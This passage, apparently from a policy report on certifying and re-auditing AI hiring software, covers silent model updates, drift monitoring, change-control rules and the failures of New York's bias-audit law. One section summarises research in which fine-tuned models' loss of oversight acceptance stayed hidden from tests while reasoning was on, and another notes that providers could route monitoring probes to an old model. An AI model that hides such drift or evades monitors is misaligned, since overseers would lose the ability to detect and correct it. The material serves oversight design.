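Rates differed widely between providers. Endpoints at Fireworks changed 2.2 times a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. The OpenAI endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes a year (3 divided by 6.9). Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but many customers rent from a hosting company. A vendor that chooses an open model for its stability gets that stability only if the vendor, or a host it can hold to a contract, keeps the model files fixed.

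Nobody has confirmed the changes. Of the providers the researchers asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may have been hardware or software changes that no customer would notice.

### Changes that a retest can miss

An auditor who retests a changed model may still miss the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open-weight models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then used unrelated questions to test whether they sought extra resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

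One of the models, from the Qwen family, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. They looked worse only at 90 per cent, although the model's internal activations had already shifted at lower shares. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

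A vendor that turns off reasoning to save money keeps the same weights and prompt, but the system could show behaviour that did not appear in the certification test. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off and reporting the setting. The retest also needs separate results for each kind of behaviour, because in a preliminary run the overall score across seven kinds did not move even though two of them shifted clearly. Kaplan caused the behavioural drift on purpose in two small models, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in the large models that companies rent.

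### What the standards leave open

Clause 17 of the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 covers vulnerabilities, patches and updates, but it contains only a drafting note, which begins "Not sure how to tackle this." The note suggests that it is "a matter of degree" and asks how far a developer can patch a certified system before it becomes a different system and needs a new assessment. It also asks whether a certificate might stay valid indefinitely unless the system becomes, for example, less robust or less secure, and whether this would amount to certifying a type of product from a specimen.

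The next clause, on surveillance, has separate headings for periodic and continuous surveillance and an instruction to adapt the text of ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to certification schemes. ISO (2025) put a revised version of that guide to a vote that closed in October 2025, and a European catalogue gives its expected publication date as March 2027. The revised version's contents list includes surveillance but has no heading for software updates.

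The one-sentence public abstract of the August 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 does not mention updates. A job applicant or small vendor would have to buy the draft, which DIN sells from €76.70, to find out whether the drafters have answered their own question about updates. Either way, the document only gives guidance, so each scheme owner will still have to write its own rule.

ISO/IEC NP 26741, the proposal on which BSI invited comments, would set the minimum contents of an AI system's description, which would help an auditor decide whether a patched system is still the one the certificate covers. ISO/IEC JTC 1 expects the part of the ISO/IEC 42119 testing series on systems that keep learning in service to take five years or more, so a vendor whose software retrains nightly on recruiters' decisions will have no international test method to follow before about 2030.

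### Freezing the certified version

The simplest solution is to certify a single version. If the certificate names version 4.2, version 4.3 needs a new assessment. Nobody has to argue about whether a change is significant, and a buyer can check that the version number on the certificate matches the one the system displays.

With 60 releases a year, however, each version is current for about six days. A vendor that wants to keep its certificate would have to stop improving the software, and might put off fixing a security hole because the repaired version would be uncertified. Freezing the software also doesn't keep the audit result valid if the applicants change. A vendor that rents its model may not be able to freeze it at all, because the provider can alter or retire the model.

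Freezing the system suits a vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and releases new versions once or twice a year. For other vendors, a scheme could allow a short list of urgent repairs under the existing certificate if the vendor retests the software within a few days. Such a list is already a rule about which changes require a new audit.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

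Suppose the CV-screening vendor documents that it will retrain the scoring model every month on new applications, using the same method and languages. Under Article 43, the monthly versions would not need separate assessments. A version used to decide promotions would need one, because promotion is a different purpose from the one the vendor assessed.

The definition is harder to apply to changes that fall in between. A new language model might affect whether hiring software meets the Act's requirement for appropriate accuracy, but the Act does not specify how accurate is appropriate. The software's vendor also carries out its own assessment, so it would decide whether it needed another one. It cannot plan for an update that its supplier does not announce. If such an update made the software discriminate, it could be a substantial modification that nobody at the vendor knew about.

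A customer can also trigger the rule. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. For example, the supermarket chain could become responsible for the assessment if it connected the software to a language model of its own.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter version of the same idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the planned changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device's intended use stays the same. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled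 devices in December 2024.

The main difference is that an outside reviewer sees the FDA's plan before anyone uses it. A scheme for hiring software could copy this by having the certifier approve the plan during the first audit. The vendor would list the monthly retraining and the data it will use, and commit to a test with a pass mark and a way to return to the previous version if the new one fails.

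Such a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and a vendor has reason to describe them broadly, for example as "improvements to the scoring model". It can also let quality decline in small steps. If each release may have an error rate half a percentage point higher than the last, eight releases can take the software from 3 to 7 per cent without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare each new version with the certified one.

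### Continuous monitoring

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when a key assumption fails. Auditors would examine governance and other slow-changing areas at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor whatever changes quickly.

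For the CV-screening software, a certificate might be valid only while the vendor uses a named model and prompt, and while no more than 15 per cent of applicants write in Polish. The general rules already allow a certifier to supplement its audits by asking clients for electronic records and monitoring their performance in other ways, so it could collect test results every month.

Chauvin and colleagues' method shows how cheap one part of the monitoring can be. A program sends the model the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply. Many endpoints can also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to them. These fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the program averages them over several requests and compares two periods:

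S = (1/n) × sum of |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. To find out whether S is larger than chance would produce, the program mixes all the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much.

In tests on five open-weight models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method that uses 100 algebra questions per check. A certifier could therefore afford to monitor every model its clients use.

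The method only shows that something has changed. It cannot distinguish a new graphics chip from a new model, or a better model from a worse one, so an alarm should lead to a proper test. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. An hourly test that wrongly reported a change 5 per cent of the time would do so more than 400 times a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold for real endpoints, although this misses small changes.

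Providers can obstruct this kind of monitoring. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models through that gateway, which blocked the one-token request. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and send them to the old model. A scheme should treat missing data as a failed condition, because otherwise a vendor could keep its certificate by switching off the monitor.

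The applicants and the retrieved documents can change as well as the model, so monitoring the model alone is not enough. The vendor could ask recruiters to review 200 randomly chosen decisions a month without seeing the scores. At an error rate of 4 per cent, each monthly sample has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise to 6 per cent would usually take four or five months to confirm, and longer for a small group such as Polish applicants. These reviews catch lasting problems, but many people may lose a chance of a job before then.

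### Certifying the change process

A certifier can also assess how the vendor handles changes instead of assessing each version. Much of ISO/IEC 42001 works this way. The approach is easy to apply with 60 releases a year because auditors only check a sample of them.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a similar discipline for companies that build on hosted models: treat each update as a controlled change to a component, and test it before adopting it. Companies can do this only if the provider offers dated versions and keeps the old one running long enough for the test. A certifier could therefore check whether a company's contract with the provider requires notice of changes and a minimum period of overlap between versions.

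As in any management system audit, the vendor sets its own pass mark. The approach works better if the scheme sets the test and the limit, and the certifier uses the process audit to check whether the vendor runs the test before each release. The certifier then does not have to repeat all 60 tests itself.

### A rule for reassessment

A scheme owner can combine the useful parts of these approaches in a three-step rule: identify the version, classify the change and rerun a fixed test.

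The version number should refer to a list of everything that can affect a score: the code, the model and its host, the system prompt, the settings, the filters, the PDF converter and the document collection. For files the vendor holds, the list can include a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can then check within minutes whether the software on sale matches the software the laboratory tested. A vendor that rents its model has no model file to hash, so it has to rely on the provider's dated version name and on monitoring.

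The scheme then assigns each change to a class. The examples here are for the CV-screening software.

| Class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect a score | New logo, faster login page | The vendor records it, and the auditor samples the records |
| In the approved plan | Monthly retraining, dated update of the same language model | The vendor runs the fixed test before release |
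| Anything else | Different language model, new language, reasoning switched off | The certifier reassesses the software before the certificate covers it |

Unexplained changes, such as those that set off an alarm from the monitor, belong in the last class until someone finds the cause. Because the vendor sorts the changes, the auditor should pick a few from the first class and run the test on them anyway.

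Suppose the vendor makes a change in the second class. It runs the certified version and the new one on the same 1,000 CVs, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified version right | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| Certified version wrong | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The new version gets 30 CVs wrong that the certified version got right, and corrects 15 of the certified version's errors. The net increase of 15 errors raises the error rate from 3.0 to 4.5 per cent.

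McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this. The 955 CVs on which both versions were right or both were wrong contain no information about which version is better, so the test ignores them. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 45 CVs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, is

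p = 2 × [sum of C(45, x) for x from 30 to 45] / 2⁴⁵ = 0.036

or about 0.04, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. If the two versions had faced separate sets of 1,000 CVs and made the same numbers of errors, p would have been about 0.08. Using the same CVs makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences in how hard the CVs are no longer matter.

The auditor should therefore treat the new version as worse and, for now, keep the certificate for the old version only. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in error rate is 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Whether the new version still meets the requirement depends on which of the two decision rules discussed earlier applies, because its observed error rate of 4.5 per cent is below the 5 per cent limit but the upper end of its confidence interval is about 6.0 per cent.

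Next, the auditor should read the 30 newly wrong cases. If they are scattered, the new version may only be slightly worse. If 18 of them are among the 100 Polish CVs in the test, the new version has a serious fault for that group, and the auditor should record a nonconformity even if the overall rate passes. The vendor can keep selling the old version while it repairs the new one. If the vendor believes the result was bad luck, it can pay for a larger test with fresh CVs, but the scheme should count both results.

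A non-significant result needs as much care. If 20 CVs were newly wrong and 15 newly right, p would be about 0.5, but the error rate could still have risen by as much as 1.7 points. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change a test could have missed. A scheme can also set the largest acceptable increase in advance and extend the certificate only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit. A limit of 1 point or less calls for a test of more than 1,000 CVs, because even if 15 were newly wrong and 15 newly right, the error rate could have risen by about 1.1 points.

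The vendor should run the certified version again alongside the new one, rather than compare the new results with the old log. The certified version may have passed its test partly because its random outputs happened to be good. It would probably be less lucky in a second run, so even an unchanged system would tend to fail more cases it had passed than pass cases it had failed. Rerunning the certified version also lets the same grader judge both versions, and Kaplan argues that most of the grader's biases then cancel out. For a rented model, this works only while the provider keeps the old version available. Where possible, the vendor should first compare two runs of the certified version, which ought to show no real difference.

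The fixed test becomes less useful over time because, after dozens of releases, the vendor's engineers will know which CVs cause trouble and may adjust the software to suit them. The scheme owner can replace a quarter of the CVs each year with recent applications and run the certified version on those too, which would also help reveal changes among applicants. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 60 releases a year and a limit of 0.05, up to three harmless releases a year will look significantly different by chance, and about half of those will look worse. The scheme should state beforehand how the vendor may check such a result, or engineers who are sure their release is harmless will learn to ignore the test.

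## How audits under existing rules have turned out

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, so it would apply to many uses of the CV-screening software. Researchers and a state auditor have since examined how well the law works.

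### What Local Law 144 requires

The duties fall on employers rather than software vendors. If the supermarket chain used the CV-screening software in New York, it would need a bias audit less than a year old from an independent auditor. It would also have to publish a summary on its website and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) does not count an auditor as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either company. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

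The auditor calculates the share of applicants whom the tool selects in each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It then compares each group with the most successful one:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the men's impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

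For tools that only score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and the chain interviews only the top tenth:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 0.92 |
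| Score in the top tenth | 65 (13%) | 35 (7%) | 0.54 |

The required audit would report 0.92. The auditor would have followed the rule correctly, so the fault lies in the rule, which does not measure who gets an interview. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the law's metrics for not representing how employers use these tools.

### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers whether the search had missed anything.

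| Employers | Number | Audit report found | Notice to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have sent their notices by email. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two supermarket chains could therefore use the same CV-screening software and only one need an audit, because it gives the software's score more weight than any other criterion. Outsiders cannot see how much weight each chain gives the score, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null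 compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The study covered only the law's first months, and most employers in its sample hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops and warehouses. But a longer search also found few audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

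Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began.

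This is a good reason not to treat the published audits as typical, though it doesn't prove that employers hid bad results. The employer that removed its report may have stopped using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would make bad results harder to withhold, but employers could still decide that their tools are outside the law's scope.

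### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the 116 audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is compatible with the much lower share in the earlier study, because an audit contains many ratios and one below 0.8 is enough for the audit to be counted. The later study also covered more audits.

Fifty-four per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides by the highest rate. The main reason was that auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparator, the group whose rate goes in the denominator. The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but it does not specify whether such a group can still be the comparator.

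Suppose the software selects 60 per cent of group A, 50 per cent of group B and 42 per cent of group C, and group A makes up 1 per cent of applicants. An auditor who compares every group with group A gets a ratio of 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 for group C, which is below four-fifths. An auditor who uses group B gets 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, which is above it. Both have the same data and formula, so even a requirement as prescriptive as this one can fail to give reproducible results. Adding a sentence to the rule that specifies the comparison group would fix this.

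Missing data are harder to deal with. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but not how much this could change the result. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range. If s of the n known applicants in a group were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

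s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

on the assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. In the example with 40 successful women out of 100, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

In the audits that disclosed how much information was missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. A standard could require auditors to publish such a range next to every ratio, with almost no extra work.

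Some audits may have revealed nothing about the tool. The rule allows test data when an employer does not have enough real data for a statistically significant audit, and 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores do not depend on an applicant's group, so with a large enough sample every group's ratio would be close to 1 however biased the tool was. The rule requires an explanation of how the test data were produced, but it does not require the tool itself to score the test applicants.

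Audits that used real data had problems too. Auditors can legally pool applications from several employers that use the same tool, which can give small employers a usable sample. But readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to include results from the same analyses. The employers may also have set different cut-off scores, so a pooled ratio may not describe any of them.

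The yearly audits were also of little use for tracking change over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, so they would have missed any drift since then. Others replaced the previous report at the same web address. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a ratio differed because the tool had changed or only because the applicants had.

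Despite these gaps, some companies made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public report omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

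### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a hotline that worked perfectly would probably receive few complaints, because applicants who never get a notice may not know that software was involved.

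The review also served as an unplanned test of reproducibility. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. No court has confirmed these violations, and some companies may account for more than one. Still, a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this large.

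The main failure here was in enforcement. When the department decided whether companies had complied, it didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both. Clearer rules would have helped only if its staff had used them.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts Local Law 144 audits. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, saying that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate proactively, although Wright and colleagues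 had written that the law gave it no power to do so.

The department may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, although many of Levine's early initiatives concern prices and subscriptions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspections would expose missing audits, but they would not correct the scoring rate or settle which group to use as the comparator.

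### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including how they assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation algorithms create for society. The European Commission designates which platforms and search engines are covered, so a company cannot decide for itself that it is out of scope.

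The rules on access are also stronger. Under Article 37, a platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain why if it could not complete part of the audit. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The platform must then publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

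The weakness is in the requirements. The Act calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, but neither it nor the Commission's detailed rules for the audits define an acceptable level of risk. The rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance, and they leave the auditor to decide the audit criteria.

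Suppose one video platform aims to review 90 per cent of reports about dangerous videos within a day, and another aims for 70 per cent within three days. Both can get a positive opinion if each meets its own target and its auditor accepts that target as reasonable. The opinions would be no easier to compare than the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates of two vendors with different targets for women's shortlisting rates. To compare the platforms, a reader has to look up the criteria in each report. Common measures would help more than giving auditors more access, since they already have a right to the data.

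The platform also chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. Even with these limits, the auditor, like a certifier, still has a reason to keep its client happy.

### What auditors have to work with

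Auditors face similar problems outside these two laws. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI and compared their needs with the tools available. Many tools helped auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but they lacked support for other tasks, such as discovering harms and getting someone to act on the findings. In New York, for example, auditors had a formula for impact ratios but no effective way to make employers publish them.

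Poor records make audits harder. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. When records are missing, an auditor has to reconstruct how the developer collected and labelled its data or leave the question open, even if the audit standard specifies which records are needed.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the August 2026 review of system-wide audits mentioned earlier, found even less established practice. Its researchers screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, about two-thirds of which were only concepts or proposals. Only 26 of the 58 used the word "auditor" for anyone involved. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and the documents assessed 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust.

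The review is good evidence that researchers had not agreed on a method, but weak evidence about how certification bodies work in 2026. Its search ended in November 2024, before most of the standards for AI audits existed, and it excluded ISO standards. The academic databases it used may also have missed audits by companies and community groups.

Some of the problems found in audits come from having no common standard. One study claimed to audit systems that classify skin cancer but measured only the model. A requirement to define what is being audited would have exposed the difference. Other problems come from a lack of access. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside suppliers. Researchers who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics left out some of its tools because they could not get access to them.

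### Whether certification improves results

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have much of a record, and no published study appears to have compared harm from AI at certified companies with harm at similar uncertified companies. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied an older management system standard, ISO 9001, which covers quality. They compared Californian companies that adopted it with similar companies that did not, using a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

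The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the standard from the kind of company that adopts it, because a well-run company may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to grow. The injury figures are the closest parallel to AI, since they concern harm to people rather than business success, but they are also the least impressive. They give little reason to expect an AI management system certificate by itself to make hiring decisions much fairer.

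There is stronger evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution research that found false data from both companies and their auditors. One of the studies, by Duflo and colleagues (2013), was a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Those firms tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

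The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid and how much from checking their work. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than a company's oversight of its AI. But both groups of factories faced the same emissions limit, so the improvement came from better incentives and supervision rather than from a better standard. The same arrangement is worth testing with auditors of hiring software.

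A serious incident at a certified company does not by itself show that the auditors made a mistake. Suppose the CV-screening vendor has a valid certificate that covers the software, and an update causes the software to reject every Polish applicant for a week. The certificate was not a guarantee against this. To judge the audit, someone would have to find out which checks the vendor had in place and whether it carried them out.

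If the vendor's risk assessment required a test for each language and nobody ever ran one, the auditors probably missed a nonconformity. If the vendor ran the tests until the audit and then stopped, the first audit could not have caught the lapse, but the next surveillance audit might have. If the vendor ran the tests properly and the software still passed, the tests or their pass mark were inadequate, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves both to the vendor. To find out whether certification prevents such incidents, researchers would also need to know how often they happen at similar uncertified companies.
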